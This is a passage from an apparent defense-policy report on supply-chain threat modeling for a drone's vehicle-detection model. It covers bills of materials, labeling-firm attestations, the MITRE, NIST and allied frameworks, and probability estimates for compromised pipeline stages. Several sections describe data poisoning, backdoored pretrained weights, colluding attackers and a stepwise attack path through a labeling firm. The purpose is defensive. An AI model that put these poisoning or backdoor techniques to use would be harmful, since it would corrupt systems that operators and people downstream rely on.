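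An investigator can then trace the weights back to each batch and worker ID. If the contractor's statement includes a label file that doesn't match anything the labeling firm signed, someone changed or replaced the file along the way. The mismatch would reveal that an intruder altered labels after the firm's reviewers approved them, unless the intruder had also stolen the firm's private key.

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed that statement about those exact files. It doesn't show that the work was honest, and it may not show who did it. If six people at the subcontractor share one ID number, a record with a valid signature will still name the wrong person for most of their work.

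A contractor can easily check a vendor's attestation that a file contains no executable code by scanning the file again. An attestation about labels is harder to test, because the contractor has to pay someone else to relabel a sample of the tiles. But the contractor's auditors can use the signed records to see who labeled what, and the records make it harder for the labeling firm to deny what it delivered.

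### The case for making AIBOMs mandatory

Friedman and Leiserson argue that the government should eventually require AI bills of materials (AIBOMs). Buyers can't respond quickly to a newly discovered threat if they don't know what is in their systems. Vendors also have more reason to choose reliable data and models if customers can see where they came from. The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries have published 48 "minimum elements" for AI, but none are mandatory, so buyers have little to rely on.

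Under their gradual plan, contractors would first keep their own inventories and answer questions about them while government and industry agreed on what an AIBOM must contain. The memo's sample legislation gives officials 540 days to settle the contents and another 180 to put the requirement into contract rules, about two years in total. Friedman and Leiserson warn that an earlier mandate could force vendors to fill in a different form for each customer. The gradual approach could also avoid some of the Army's trouble, because vendors would help decide which questions were reasonable.

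A proposal in Congress would have moved faster. In June 2026, Bynum's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed barring the Defense Department from buying AI unless the contractor first submitted an AIBOM and could provide an updated one within 48 hours of a request. The amendment uses nearly all the fields in the memo's sample legislation and adds a history of who changed each component, when and why. It is missing from its alphabetical place in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a list of amendments for floor debate, so it probably never got a vote.

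The main objection is that fields nobody can verify create false confidence. Friedman and Leiserson count it as an advantage that a customer can easily tell whether an AIBOM exists and has the right format, but that also makes it tempting to check nothing else. A contractor that needs a complete AIBOM to win a contract has a reason to write "None" where the honest answer is "We don't know," and a busy program office may skip an audit because the form is complete. The Smurf pilot supports part of this objection, since its complete forms didn't show whether models were secure. The team didn't measure whether readers became overconfident, which would be worth testing.

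The objection is stronger against using an AIBOM to decide whether a system is safe than against using one to find systems with a known problem. Suppose researchers discover a backdoor in a pretrained model that 40 defense systems use. Thirty AIBOMs name the model and six list it as a parent, but four omit it because a vendor renamed it. A search would find 36 of the 40 systems in an afternoon. That is a large benefit, provided the commanders using the other four aren't told their systems are unaffected.

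A central collection of AIBOMs would also help attackers, because it would show which labeling firms and software versions each weapon depends on. Bynum's amendment would have required guidance on storing the lists securely.

A program office could require the useful parts of a bill of materials in its next contract without waiting for Congress. It could require automated checks wherever they exist and make suppliers mark every other entry as copied or unknown. If it penalized false entries but not unknown ones, a labeling firm would have less reason to guess who was working at its subcontractor.

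## How do existing threat-modeling frameworks divide the pipeline?

Most published frameworks for AI threat modeling start with the components that a bill of materials would list for the vehicle detector, such as datasets, weights and software packages, rather than the companies named in its contracts. A team that follows such a framework closely could write a long list of threats without noticing that several involve the same labeling firm.

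### Components and parties

In their Sandia survey, Smith and Ingram sort threats by component into five groups: trained models, data, software, hardware and the run-time environment, meaning the programs a model needs to run on a particular device. This shows technical differences that a list of companies would miss. For example, a pretrained model may come from one vendor, but the weights and the code in the download need different checks. A program office that lists only its suppliers might also overlook attacks on hardware. Smith and Ingram cite research in which attackers with physical access to a graphics processor extracted an entire model from the unencrypted traffic between the processor and the rest of the computer.

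A list of components doesn't readily show who works on each one. For the detector, "data" is one component, but the program office, the prime contractor, the labeling firm and the subcontractor all shape it. A threat model that lists data poisoning without identifying who could do it doesn't show whose work to check.

A component list can also split one company's influence across several entries. Suppose the vendor of the pretrained model also runs the hosted model that the labeling firm uses to suggest bounding boxes. The vendor can then affect both the starting weights and the labels, but these are separate components, and different engineers may review them.

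A party view starts with the companies and lists everything each one can change. If the labeling firm labels both the training and test tiles, both jobs appear in its entry, so a reader can see that the firm's work would be checked against its own labels. But the party view tends to leave out attackers who have no role in the program, such as an army that sets out inflatable tanks. It can also lead people to judge a company as a whole, even though a vendor with honest staff may still ship a vulnerable library.

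| Problem in the detector program | In a component list | In a party list |
|---|---|---|
| One firm labels the training and test tiles | Two entries that look unrelated | One entry |
| The vendor's model also suggests labels | Two entries that look unrelated | One entry |
| The vendor's download could contain a backdoor or malware | Two entries, with different checks | One entry, easily reduced to "do we trust the vendor?" |
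| An enemy army disguises its vehicles | Part of the data entry | No entry |

### The allied guidance and its six components

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) names six components of the AI supply chain: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. Its guidance is for organizations that build or buy AI systems, and it includes questions for buyers to ask vendors about each component, with infrastructure and hardware covered together. The centre published the guidance on October 16, 2025, and the current text dates from March 5, 2026. Agencies from seven other countries joined the centre, including the NSA, which released the guidance in March 2026.

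| Component | What buyers should ask about | An example from the vehicle detector |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Where it comes from; how the supplier keeps it accurate, prevents tampering and limits the harm from a leak | Which flights supplied the tiles, and who drew the boxes |
| Models | How the supplier knows that nobody has altered a saved model or hidden malware in it; how the model copes with unusual inputs | Whether the vendor's weights match a hash it supplied directly |
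| Software | How the supplier keeps libraries from adding vulnerabilities | Which version of the object-detection package is on the training server |
| Infrastructure and hardware | How the supplier limits the ways in | Who can log in to the training server |
| Third-party services | How the supplier avoids harm from another company's poor security | What happens to the tiles if the labeling firm's cloud provider has a breach |

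The third-party services category overlaps with the others on this list, since those components often come from third parties too. The detector's labeling firm, for example, could go under either training data or third-party services. The choice matters because much of the agencies' best advice on suppliers is in the third-party section, where they suggest contracts that give the buyer a right to audit, limit what the supplier may do with the buyer's data, and state who is responsible for what. A team that files the labeling firm under training data could ask all the data questions and forget to ask for audit rights.

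The agencies mention inaccurate labeling only as a result of poor data collection, which they classify as unintentional. A bribed labeler would belong under data poisoning, but they don't mention labelers when they describe poisoning.

The buyer may also be unable to check some of the answers, such as the labeling firm's statement that it reviews one box in ten. The agencies also recommend storing outside data on an isolated system and testing it there before use, so that buyers don't rely on answers alone.

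Some of the agencies' technical advice works only if suppliers are independent of each other. The agencies suggest training several models on different datasets and comparing them, since a compromised dataset may make one model's answers stand out. For the detector, this could mean hiring two labeling firms. If both firms passed work to the same subcontractor, both models could make the same mistake, and the comparison wouldn't reveal it. The agencies also warn that a performance test is invalid if someone has poisoned the reference data as well as the training data, but they don't mention that one firm might have supplied both.

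### Catalogs of attacks

The agencies link their guidance to two catalogs that divide the problem by attack. One is *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalog from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. It organizes attacks on AI systems by what the adversary is trying to do at each step. The 2026.07 release has 16 of these aims, which MITRE calls tactics, and lists specific techniques for achieving them.

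An attack on the detector through a stolen password might go as follows:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker reads engineers' papers and blog posts, and perhaps job advertisements, to learn which firm labels the tiles.
2. Credential access: the attacker steals a reviewer's password.
3. Initial access: the attacker logs in to the labeling firm's server.
4. Persistence: the attacker changes labels, and the changes remain after the firm resets the password.
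5. Impact: the fielded detector misses armored vehicles.

Writing out the steps shows defenders several places to stop the attack. For example, if the firm requires a physical security key to log in, the stolen password may be useless. But the sequence describes an intruder better than a bribed worker, who already has a password and permission to change labels. Only the last two steps apply to that worker, and most of the usual defenses against break-ins don't.

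MITRE also rates each technique's maturity. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), "Feasible" means a technique has worked in a research setting. The other ratings, "Demonstrated" and "Realized," reflect stronger evidence. These ratings help a test team avoid spending all its time on attacks that exist only in academic papers, but they don't measure how likely anyone is to use a technique against this detector.

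MITRE writes mainly for people who defend systems or test them by imitating attackers. MITRE (2026) describes scripts that let defenders rehearse attacks on AI systems, beginning with prompt injection against an organization's chatbots. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads. Prompt injection is no use for testing a detector that only draws boxes around objects, so the program's testers would have to write their own scripts.

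ATLAS covers third parties mostly as routes into the target. An older edition kept by MISP, a project for sharing threat information, describes compromising the supply chain as a way to gain initial access. Entries in the current release have fields for a technique's maturity and the kinds of AI it applies to, but none for the company an attacker would go through or for who could detect the attack there.

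The other catalog is the taxonomy in NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). People who design, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems can use it voluntarily. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. The March 2025 edition added an index that gives each attack a code. In a presentation, Vassilev said the index would help companies build products that check compliance. The allied agencies already use the codes in their guidance.

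The codes describe what an attack does, not who carries it out. If a labeler ruined the detector's overall accuracy, the code would be NISTAML.013, for data poisoning. If the labeler planted a backdoor, it would be NISTAML.023. The codes would be the same if an intruder did these things with a stolen password. This helps researchers compare similar attacks, but it doesn't help a program office decide whether to audit the labeling firm's staff or its server.

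NIST's index treats suppliers unevenly. It has a heading for supply chain attacks, but the only attack listed there is model poisoning, so a vendor's tampered weights can count as a supply chain attack while a subcontractor's tampered labels appear elsewhere. The section on supply chain attacks does cover poisoned data, but it is in the chapter on generative AI, and NIST would class a vehicle detector as predictive AI. Cisco, which employs two of the co-authors, explains that NIST left supply chain attacks out of its diagram of generative AI attacks because they are not violations specific to a model. That makes sense for a taxonomy of attacks on models, but someone who relied on the diagram could overlook the labeling firm. On its web record for Vassilev and colleagues' report, NIST also flags an error on the index's first page, so a program that copies the index's codes into a contract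 should check for corrections.

### What to request from suppliers

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (version 1.0, 2025) divides the pipeline by component (data, model, application and infrastructure) and by activity (making a model or integrating it into a product). It includes a table of threats, remedies and consequences for most of the eight combinations. It also has separate advice for executives, security staff and AI engineers.

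Splitting production from use fits the detector fairly well, because the vendor makes a general model and the prime contractor adapts it. The same kind of threat then gets a separate entry for each company. For example, someone might poison the vendor's web data years before the program starts, or the contractor's tiles during fine-tuning, and the contractor has records only for the tiles.

In its account of data poisoning, the coalition also notes that people who clean and label data may introduce errors "accidentally or intentionally." It warns against assuming that a model is safe because an organization built it in-house, since an insider with access to storage could alter the weights and leave little trace. For the detector, the threat model would therefore include the prime contractor's own staff.

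Its most useful contribution is a list of evidence to request from companies that host models:

- cryptographic proof that their systems match the declared setup
- reports from vulnerability scans
- access logs
- signed records that trace a model from development to use
- independent security assessments

The coalition says buyers need this evidence because they may be unable to see past the contract with a service provider, even when they are responsible for the result. A program office could adapt the list for its labeling firm by asking for logs of who opened and changed each batch, the results of an independent relabeling of 1,000 tiles, and the name of every subcontractor. The coalition doesn't make this adaptation itself. Much of its paper concerns language models and the document databases connected to them, which the drone doesn't have.

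The coalition criticizes ATLAS, a Google framework and a Microsoft framework for concentrating on threats to finished models and neglecting development. This was somewhat unfair to ATLAS even in June 2025, because its persistence tactic already covered poisoned training data. MITRE has since added a tactic for intruders who move from one system to another, including into training pipelines. The criticism is stronger on provenance, because knowing the techniques in ATLAS doesn't establish where a particular set of weights came from.

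### When attackers work together

These frameworks mostly consider one attacker at a time, but a backdoored detector may need one person to alter labels and another to paint trucks. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, June 2026) examines how attackers could help each other. It defines collusion as explicit coordination in which one attack's results improve another, and it names eight roles from which an attack could come.

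| Role in the study | Closest match in the detector program |
|---|---|
| Data owner | Program office, or a company that sold it imagery |
| Data provider | Prime contractor, labeling firm and subcontractor |
| Code provider | Maintainers of the training software |
| Model provider | Vendor of the pretrained model |
| Model trainer | Prime contractor |
| Model owner | Program office or prime contractor, depending on the contract |
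| Service provider | Prime contractor |
| Client | Drone operators, or an enemy who captures a drone |

Labelers have no separate role in the framework. The data provider turns raw data into both the training set and the test set, so at least three companies in the detector program share that role. In the framework, a program that hired different firms to label its training and test tiles would look the same as one that used a single firm for both.

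Most of the study concerns how attacks combine. A poisoner can add unusual examples that lead a model to memorize parts of its training data. The model then responds differently to images it trained on than to new ones. Someone who can only send it images may be able to use that difference to work out which ones were in the training set. An enemy who captured a drone carrying the detector might learn that the training data included pictures of a particular airfield, and therefore that the United States had photographed it.

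Duddu and colleagues predict which attacks will combine well by comparing what one attack changes with what another needs. If poisoning makes a model memorize more, and a second attack works better on models that memorize, the two attackers have a reason to cooperate, but not if the effects conflict. They found that this rule matched the results of 40 earlier papers, 28 of which paired poisoning with a later attack, and then tested it on five combinations that nobody had tried.

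| Attack that came first | Attack that followed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planting a backdoor during training | Copying the model by querying it | Copies usually became less accurate |
| Copying the model | Guessing whether one group made up 45 or 55 percent of the training data | Accuracy rose from 70 to 99 percent on one collection of faces and from 55 to 93 percent on another |
| Reconstructing training images | Guessing the makeup of the training data | Accuracy rose by 11 to 24 points |
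| Reconstructing training images | Guessing a person's sex or race | Scores rose by 4 to 5 points out of 100 |
| Reconstructing training images | Identifying which images the model had trained on | The share identified rose from 1.5 to 3.5 percent on one collection and from 2.5 to 2.8 percent on another |

Four combinations helped the later attacker, as the rule predicted. Some of the gains were large, but the last one in the table was only from 2.5 to 2.8 percent, or about three more images identified out of the 1,000 training images in the test set. Replacing too much of the attacker's own data with reconstructed images undid part of the gain, probably because the reconstructions were inexact.

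The backdoor experiment is the only one with an attack during training, and the rule correctly predicted that the backdoor wouldn't help the later attacker. But the backdoor did so much damage that the result is hard to interpret. On one set of photographs, poisoning 5 percent of the training data cut the original model's accuracy from 62 to 34 percent. A copy of such an inaccurate model will also be inaccurate, and testers would notice the low accuracy long before anyone tried to copy the model. The evidence that poisoning can strengthen later attacks therefore comes from the earlier papers, not from these experiments.

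The examples fit defense programs only loosely. The experiments used public images of faces and everyday objects. Most of the later attacks steal information about the training data, while the program office mainly fears that the drone will miss vehicles. Reconstructing training images also required full access to the model. The prime contractor has that access, but an outsider would need to steal the weights or recover them from a captured drone. Duddu and colleagues point out that attackers with enough access may not need a partner.

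A larger gap is that the study doesn't cover pairs of attackers who both act before or during training, which may be the most worrying pairs in a divided supply chain. For example, the maker of a malicious add-on like the one Rahaman and colleagues built would need an accomplice who can supply marked images. A labeler who sees only one queue of tiles could choose wrong labels much more effectively if an accomplice at the prime contractor shared a copy of the whole dataset.

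### Which frameworks cover verification and overlapping roles?

Of these frameworks, the coalition's paper is the most useful on who can see or verify a stage, because it identifies gaps in what the buyer can see and lists evidence that could fill them. The allied agencies' framework comes next, with its audit rights and questions for vendors. Both catalogs and the collusion study cover what an attacker knows or can reach in much more detail than what a defender can see.

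| Framework | Unit of analysis | Can the buyer verify a stage? | One firm in several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied guidance | Component | Partly, through questions, tests and audit rights | Not covered |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attacker's aim and technique | Not covered for individual suppliers | Not covered |
| NIST taxonomy | Attack | Not covered for individual suppliers | Only as one attacker with several kinds of access |
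| Coalition for Secure AI | Component and stage | Yes, mainly for companies that host models | Not covered |
| Duddu and colleagues | Pair of attacks | Not covered | Possible in the notation, but without a worked example |

Duddu and colleagues come closest to handling a firm with several roles. They describe an attacker using seven sets of characteristics, including a set of roles, so an analyst could enter the prime contractor as data provider, model trainer and service provider at once. But their method for predicting collusion compares attacks and doesn't show what becomes easier when one company holds all three roles. The contractor could alter a label, train on it and approve the result without coordinating with anyone outside the company.

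### Adding three columns to a component list

A program office can start to fix this without a new framework by adding columns to the component list in its bill of materials. The new columns would record the parties that can change each component, the evidence about their work, and any supplier that also appears elsewhere. The entries below are invented.

| Component | Parties that can change it | Evidence, and who produced it | Shared suppliers |
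|---|---|---|---|
| Imagery | Program office; satellite company | Flight records, from the program office; nothing from before the satellite company's delivery | None known |
| Training labels | Labeling firm; subcontractor; vendor whose model suggests boxes | Signed batches, from the labeling firm; 1,000 relabeled tiles, from an outside auditor | Labeling firm also makes the test labels; vendor also supplies the pretrained model |
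| Test labels | Labeling firm | Review notes, from the labeling firm | Labeling firm also makes the training labels |
| Pretrained weights | Vendor; university that made the parent model | Matching hash, checked by the prime contractor; a description of the training data, from the vendor | Vendor's model also suggests labels |
| Training software | Package maintainers; prime contractor | Version list and malware scan, from the prime contractor | Prime contractor also produces the final weights |
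| Final weights | Prime contractor | Training logs, from the prime contractor | Prime contractor also controls the training software |

The party column should name companies, because "data provider" could mean three different firms. It should include anyone who can change the component, even if that isn't part of their job. A cloud company that stores the labels belongs there if its administrators can overwrite them.

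The evidence column should include the name of whoever produced the evidence. In this table, the only evidence about the test labels comes from the firm that drew them. The auditor's relabeled tiles are better evidence about the training labels, but only if the auditor chose the tiles and the labeling firm didn't know which ones in advance. If there is no evidence, the cell should be marked "no evidence". Automated file checks like those in the AI Risk Scanning pilot can fill some cells with little effort, but only those about files.

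To complete the last column, the team can sort the party names and look for repeats. Here the labeling firm appears beside both the training labels and the test labels. If the test set has 20,000 tiles, having government analysts relabel it would cost the program office far less than replacing the firm on a million training tiles. Having workers draw the boxes on possible armored vehicles without seeing the model's suggestions would be a fairly cheap remedy for the vendor's double role.

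The prime contractor's repeated involvement is harder to avoid, since someone has to assemble the system. The program office could ask for copies of the training logs as the work happens, so that if the contractor later rewrote its logs, they wouldn't match the office's copies.

The search for repeats can also find pairs of companies that could cooperate in an attack. If an attack requires both a marked image and a malicious software add-on, the team can check whether the satellite company and the software's maintainers share an owner, contractor or employee. The check reaches only as far down the supply chain as suppliers disclose names. Two labeling firms may look independent in the table because neither has disclosed that it sends work to the same office.

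## How can trust and likelihood be assigned to stages that nobody fully sees?

A component list with columns for parties and evidence can show a test team that one labeling firm appears twice, but it doesn't show which attack to test first. To decide that, the team has to estimate how likely an attacker is to compromise each stage. The evidence for these estimates is thin, because the vehicle detector's labeling firm has answered some questions, the vendor has answered few, and documented attacks on military training data are too rare to support statistics.

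### Will someone try, and would it work?

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30) is a good starting point. Assessors using it estimate how likely an adversary is to start an attack and how likely the attack is to do harm once it starts, then combine the two. The estimates have to cover a stated period, such as the next year.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that someone will try to corrupt the detector's labels this year, and a 30 percent chance that an attempt would succeed undetected. The chance of an undetected compromise is 0.10 × 0.30, or 3 percent. A 60 percent chance of an attempt and a 5 percent chance of success would also give 3 percent, but the program office should respond differently. In the first case, attempts are rare but more likely to succeed, so the office should check more labels. In the second, attempts are common and the controls stop most of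 them, so cutting those controls to save money would be dangerous.

Estimating the chance that an attack is attempted also takes different experts from estimating the chance that it succeeds. Bryant (2025), in *Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees*, leaves the chance of an attempt to intelligence specialists and deals only with the chance of success. The detector's testers can measure part of the chance of success by altering labels in a copy of the training set, but they can't learn from such tests whether a foreign intelligence service wants to do the same.

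NIST bases the likelihood of a deliberate attack on the adversary's intent, capability and targeting. In a pipeline with many contractors, the adversary's access and chance of getting caught should have their own columns. The entries below are judgments about the invented program.

| Stage | Access | Capability needed | Motive | Chance of getting caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furnished imagery | A few officials and suppliers; any army can set out decoys | Low for decoys, moderate for altering files | Strong for an army that expects to face the drone | Low for decoys |
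| Labels | Hundreds of workers, and anyone with a stolen password | Low | Strong for a foreign intelligence service, weak for most workers | Low if the attacker changes few labels |
| Pretrained model | The vendor's staff, and anyone who can poison its web data | High, since the backdoor must survive fine-tuning | Weak for the vendor, which could lose its customers | Low, since the weights explain little |
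| Training | A small team at the prime contractor, or an intruder on its servers | Moderate | Strong for a foreign intelligence service | Moderate, since there are logs and few suspects |
| Updates | Most of the people above, again | Depends on the route | Stronger once the drone is in use | Moderate, since testers can compare versions |

Access and capability mostly affect whether an attack would succeed, while motive and the chance of getting caught mostly affect whether anyone tries.

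NIST offers a scale for rating evidence of attempted attacks, based on who has seen them. An attack is "confirmed" if the organization has seen it, "expected" if its peers or partners have, and "anticipated" if a trusted source has reported it. Below those are "predicted" and "possible." Malicious code in vision software has been at least "anticipated" since the 2024 attack on the Ultralytics package. A bribed military labeler is probably only "predicted," because analysts have warned about insiders but no confirmed case appears to be public. Attacks that go unnoticed tend to get low ratings, so a low rating for label tampering is weak evidence that it isn't happening.

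Past cases can sometimes provide a starting estimate of likelihood. Bryant cites a study that found 83 confirmed cases of Defense Department insiders taking information between 1985 and 2017. Given the size of the workforce, that is roughly one person in a million each year, or one in 100,000 if nine out of ten escape detection. At the higher rate, a labeling subcontractor with 300 workers would have a 0.3 percent chance of employing someone who takes information in a given year.

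That rate is probably too low for labelers. The cases involved stolen information, not altered data. An intelligence service that wants to corrupt a particular detector will also look for a recruit at the right company instead of waiting for a volunteer. The rate is meaningless for anonymous crowd workers, because an attacker can just open an account.

### Trust as a claim with evidence behind it

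A program office can investigate a specific claim, such as "nobody has deliberately mislabeled the armored vehicles," and grade the evidence for it, whereas general trust in a labeling firm is hard to check. From strongest to weakest, the grades are usually the office's own inspection, a third party's check, a statement from the supplier, and no evidence.

The value of each grade depends on how often the check would miss a real problem. Let *p* be the chance of a compromise before the check, and *m* the chance that the check would miss one. If the check finds nothing, and honest work always passes, the chance of a compromise becomes

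*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

The table starts from a 5 percent chance that someone has tampered with the labels.

| Grade of evidence | Example | Chance of missing a compromise | Estimate after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct inspection | Government analysts recheck 10,000 labels chosen at random | 13.5% | 0.7% |
| Third-party check | An auditor reviews a smaller sample | 40% | 2.1% |
| Supplier's statement | The firm writes that it knows of no tampering | 95% | 4.8% |
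| Nothing | The firm doesn't answer | 100% | 5% |

The 13.5 percent comes from the earlier audit example, which assumes that 200 labels in a million are altered and that reviewers recognize every altered one they check. The other miss rates are invented. The supplier's statement barely changes the estimate because a firm with an undiscovered intruder would make the same statement.

The order of the grades can change depending on the claim being assessed. Government engineers can inspect every number in an open-weight model and learn almost nothing about backdoors, since Choudhary and colleagues proved that some are practically undetectable in the weights. For judging whether a model has a backdoor, a third party's review of the vendor's training records could be more informative than inspecting the weights directly.

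*RIoTS* (Kieras, Farooq and Zhu, 2019), a method for assessing suppliers of internet-connected devices, measures trust by how accurately a supplier describes its product. The score is the number of functions the supplier describes correctly, divided by the total number of functions that it describes or that the product has. The same measure could apply to a labeling firm's description of its procedures. If the firm reports nine practices, and an auditor confirms eight and finds two that the firm left out, its trust score is 8/11, or 73 percent.

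The measure usefully penalizes omissions as well as false statements. But it penalizes a hidden subcontractor no more than a wrong office address, and the buyer can't calculate the score until someone has found the omissions. Kieras and colleagues then multiply the chance that the system stays secure by the trust score, which would lower a 95 percent chance to 69 percent. That is too harsh for the detector, because a firm can describe its procedures badly without anyone having tampered with its labels.

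### Combining five estimates

Suppose the team gives each stage a range for the yearly chance of an undetected compromise. These numbers are invented too.

| Stage | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Furnished imagery | 0.5% | 2% |
| Labels | 1% | 10% |
| Pretrained model | 0.5% | 5% |
| Training | 0.5% | 2% |
| Updates | 1% | 3% |

If the stages are independent, the chance of a compromise somewhere in the pipeline is

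1 − ∏(1 − *p*).

The symbol ∏ means that the team multiplies together the chances that each stage stays clean. With the low figures, the result is

1 − (0.995 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.995 × 0.99) = 3.5 percent.

With the high figures, it is

1 − (0.98 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97) = 20.3 percent.

A range that wide isn't much help in deciding whether to field the detector, but it can help the team decide what to investigate. The next table shows what would happen if an inquiry settled one stage at either end of its range.

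| What the team learns | Overall chance | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 3.5–20.3% | About 17 points |
| Labels are at 1% | 3.5–12.4% | About 9 points |
| Labels are at 10% | 12.2–20.3% | About 8 points |
| Pretrained model is at 0.5% | 3.5–16.6% | About 13 points |
| Pretrained model is at 5% | 7.8–20.3% | About 13 points |

Settling the label figure cuts the uncertainty by roughly half, compared with about a quarter for the pretrained model's figure. The team should start with the labels if the two inquiries take the same time and money, but reconsider if the vendor would hand over its training records for free and a proper label audit would take six months.

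The overall chance also depends on the period. If the yearly chances stayed the same and each year were independent, it would be between 16 and 68 percent over five years. This calculation overstates the risk from the pretrained model, which the contractor may download only once.

Leaving a stage out of a threat model can distort the estimated risk more than assigning an imprecise likelihood to the stages it includes. In *Modeling and Assessment of IoT Supply Chain Security Risks*, Kieras, Farooq and Zhu (2020) analyzed a hypothetical system with 25 components, each with a 5 percent chance of failing. They calculated a 40 percent risk to the whole system. When they left out one important component and everything beneath it, the calculated risk fell to 10 percent, but omitting a different component changed it by less than half a percentage point. Raising every component's chance of failure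 by half, to 7.5 percent, increased the overall risk to 54 percent.

Kieras and colleagues conclude that analysts should usually get the structure right before they refine the probabilities, especially for the parts closest to the finished system. The advice is sensible, but the comparison favors it, because an error of one half is small next to the detector's label estimate, whose high end is ten times its low end. The detector's team needs to work on both the structure and the probabilities. For example, the detector's five stages don't explicitly include the step that compresses the model for the drone's computer, and adding it could matter more than another week of debate about the imagery.

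### When stages share a supplier

The formula assumes that compromises at different stages are independent. Shared suppliers and collusion break that assumption.

Without any assumption about how the stages are related, the overall chance is at least that of the riskiest stage and at most the sum of all five. The detector's range would then be 1 to 22 percent instead of 3.5 to 20.3 percent. Dependence between stages therefore only moderately changes the estimated chance that anything at all goes wrong.

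Whether failures are linked matters much more when a defense fails only if two things fail together. Test labels are supposed to reveal bad training labels, so the program is worst off when both are bad. A Bayesian network can represent this link. It is a diagram of events connected by arrows, in which each event's probability depends on the events leading to it.

Suppose there is a 4 percent chance that a manager at the labeling subcontractor works for an attacker. If so, the training labels and the test labels each have a 90 percent chance of being bad. If not, each has a 1 percent chance. Each set then has an overall chance of about 4.6 percent of being bad. If the two were independent, the chance that both were bad would be 0.2 percent. Because they share the manager, it is

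0.04 × 0.9² + 0.96 × 0.01² = 3.2 percent,

or about 16 times as high.

The team can also use the network to work backward from evidence. If auditors find sabotage in the training labels, the chance that the test labels are bad rises from 4.6 to 71 percent. The team should then recheck the test set before relying on any more scores.

The importance of a shared supplier depends on what it supplies. Kieras and colleagues tried *RIoTS* on a simplified self-driving car and grouped some of its suppliers under three owners. Raising one owner's chance of compromise to 25 percent increased the car's overall risk from 5.5 to 28.8 percent, but doing the same to another owner barely changed it. The parts and suppliers that mattered most were those that could make the whole system fail by themselves. A labeling firm that draws every bounding box is in that position, while a company that supplies one of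 three backup image sources probably isn't.

A department that runs many AI systems has the same problem on a larger scale. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (2026) models how the compromise of one AI vendor could spread through the banking system, with the damage depending on which banks the vendor serves. Defense officials could similarly map which labeling firms serve which programs to find the firm whose compromise would affect the most systems.

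### Pooling estimates without revealing them

The people who know the most about a stage may not want to share what they know. For example, a labeling firm might have a good idea of how often intruders attack its server but be reluctant to tell its customers.

One solution is secure multiparty computation, a set of cryptographic methods that let several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Hogan, Luther and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory propose it in *Secure Multiparty Computation for Cooperative Cyber Risk Assessment* for organizations that want to pool data about past attacks and current weaknesses. The Pentagon sponsored their work.

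A simple version splits numbers. For example, three companies might estimate the chance of an attack on a labeling firm at 2, 6 and 10 percent.

1. Each company splits its number into three random pieces that add up to it. The company with the estimate of 2 might split it into 15, −20 and 7.
2. It keeps one piece and gives one to each of the other companies.
3. Each company adds the three pieces it now holds and announces only the total.
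4. The three totals add up to 18, so the average estimate is 6 percent.

No company has seen another's estimate or had to explain its method. The same approach can handle the formula for the whole pipeline, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition:

ln(1 − overall chance) = the sum of ln(1 − *p*) for all the stages.

Each company would enter the logarithm for its own stage, and the program office would learn only the overall chance. That wouldn't help the detector's testers much, because they need to know which stage to test first. They could ask for a different result, such as the name of the stage with the highest estimate.

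According to Hogan and colleagues, the inputs stay private even if a limited number of participants share data with each other. The main drawback is slowness, because the computers have to exchange so much information. MIT News describes a platform called SCRAM that uses the technique to pool companies' security data. Each company contributes encrypted data, then uses its own key to help decrypt only the final answer.

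Cryptography can't stop a company from entering a false estimate. A labeling firm that believed its risk was 10 percent could enter 1 percent, and the secrecy that protects the other companies would also hide the lie. With only four or five companies, an outside auditor bound by nondisclosure agreements might be simpler, and could ask for the reasons behind each estimate.

### Four ways to score a stage with no evidence

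Sometimes a supplier gives no useful answer. Suppose an audit has established that the label risk is 3 percent, but the vendor of the pretrained model won't discuss its training, so the team's estimate for the model is still 0.5 to 5 percent. If compromised labels and a compromised model would be equally serious, what the team tests first depends on how it scores the silent vendor.

| Scoring rule | Entry for the pretrained model | What the team tests first |
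|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 5% | A backdoor in the pretrained model |
| Middle value | 2.75% | Altered labels |
| Range | 0.5–5% | Probably the pretrained model, since its true risk could be above or below that of the labels |
| Separate mark | "Unknown" | Altered labels, with some testing time reserved for the model |

The middle value is the weakest choice because a vendor that knew its own risk was 4 percent would look safer by refusing to answer than by telling the truth. It is also fairly arbitrary, since the ranking depends on how the middle is calculated. Halfway between 0.5 and 5 is 2.75, which puts the pretrained model above updates, whose midpoint is 2. Using the geometric mean instead reverses the order, with 1.6 for the model and 1.7 for updates.

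Scoring the worst case gives vendors a reason to disclose, since an honest answer can only improve their score. But the 5 percent is a guess rather than a true worst case, which would be 100 percent. At 100 percent, the team would spend all its time on the suppliers that said the least, regardless of how hard their stages were to attack.

Scoring a supplier with a range shows how uncertain the assessment is. In *Supply Chain Decision Analytics*, Edwards, Kao and colleagues used ranges to assess the supply chain of a Defense Department construction project. They gave each company a lower and an upper bound for each of 24 questions. On their color chart, similar colors for the two bounds meant that the team was confident in the answer, and opposite colors meant that it lacked information. Readers could therefore tell companies that looked risky from those that had provided little information.

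Marking a stage "unknown" is most honest when the team can't defend any range. However, people tend to skip cells without a number, and a spreadsheet may leave them out of an average. The mark therefore needs a rule, such as reserving one test in five for unknown stages.

Rizzo and Blackburn, in *Test and evaluation for enhanced security*, suggest three options for a planner who has no information about a factor: make an assumption, accept the model's default value, or try several values and compare the results. They want planners to record the choice so that someone can revisit it if the facts turn out to be different. For the detector, trying several values would show that the pretrained model ranks above the labels once its risk exceeds 3 percent. The team could then ask the vendor a narrower question, such as who could change the weights before release, instead of demanding the model's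 whole training history.

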